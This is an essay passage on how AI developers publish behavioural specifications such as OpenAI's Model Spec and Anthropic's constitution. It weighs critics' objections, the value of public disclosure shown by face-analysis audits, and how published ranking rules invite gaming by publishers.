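Developers of language models have begun to publish longer statements. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles for its Claude models with a constitution that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. The constitution allows for people to rely on Claude if they would endorse this on reflection, such as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. In terms of the two-selves model, Anthropic sides with the reflective self. Facebook made much the same choice with its clickbait filter, but never stated it as a principle that a critic could quote.

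OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, whose guidance on lists has changed. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the February 2025 version had a section called "Use appropriate style", which gave default guidance on things like bullet points to make answers clear and usable. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this because the form of an answer should suit the individual user's language, culture and preferences, and the user's comments and context are the evidence of those preferences.

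OpenAI now treats a liking for lists as a preference to respect rather than a bias to correct. A model may also adopt a particular perspective if a user asks for one, but it may not infer from the user's politics that they want a slanted answer. Treating context as evidence about format but not about slant is a defensible value judgement, and people can argue with it because OpenAI has published it.

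The new Spec also warns about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", a phrase Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may mention that they might regret it, but it must not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. A feed built on this principle would put a note beside a teasing headline instead of hiding the headline.

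Mowshowitz approves of much of the Spec, but because OpenAI published it, he can also dispute particular rules, which nobody could do with a preference hidden in a reward model. OpenAI deleted instructions to be curious and to love humanity under the heading of style guidance, and he replies that loving humanity is not a style. He also objects to how the Spec treats a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later explicitly asks for a lava cake. Under the Spec, the later request overrides the earlier instruction, and Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that.

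A company's own interests belong in such a document too. The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its goals. Seznam.cz, which reduced clickbait less than it could have in order to keep its clicks, could add a similar line about advertising.

Writing a value down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released tests of how well the company's models follow the document (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). These tests help only if they include hard cases, such as a user who prefers paragraphs but never says so. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers.

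### Whether disclosure changes designs

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as part of making AI that more people can understand and help shape. Companies may read objections and ignore them. The best evidence that publicity can change a product comes from face analysis. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested three companies' programs that an earlier audit had publicly criticised for misclassifying the gender of darker-skinned women. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for that group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies left out of the first audit had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group.

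The auditors didn't choose the companies at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The case was also easy in one important respect, because nobody defended the errors. A company told that its filter demotes listicles may reply that this is intentional. Disclosure then gives critics a specific choice to oppose, but whether the company changes the filter will depend on what readers, publishers or regulators can do about it.

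Disclosure also helps people get around a rule. Once publishers know that the rule looks for numerals, they can write "Seven Warning Signs of a Stroke". X's published limit on asking for engagement applies from the third request, so an account can safely ask twice. Jacobs and Wallach describe American schools that manipulated their teacher-effectiveness scores, and teachers who narrowed their lessons to suit the test. A company could reasonably publish its norms and evidence but show the exact thresholds only to independent auditors.

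How much harm publishers do by getting around a rule depends on how close the rule is to its purpose. A publisher who changes "7" to "seven" in a headline escapes the number rule without helping readers. If the rule were that an article must deliver what its headline promises, the surest way to satisfy it would be to write an article that does.
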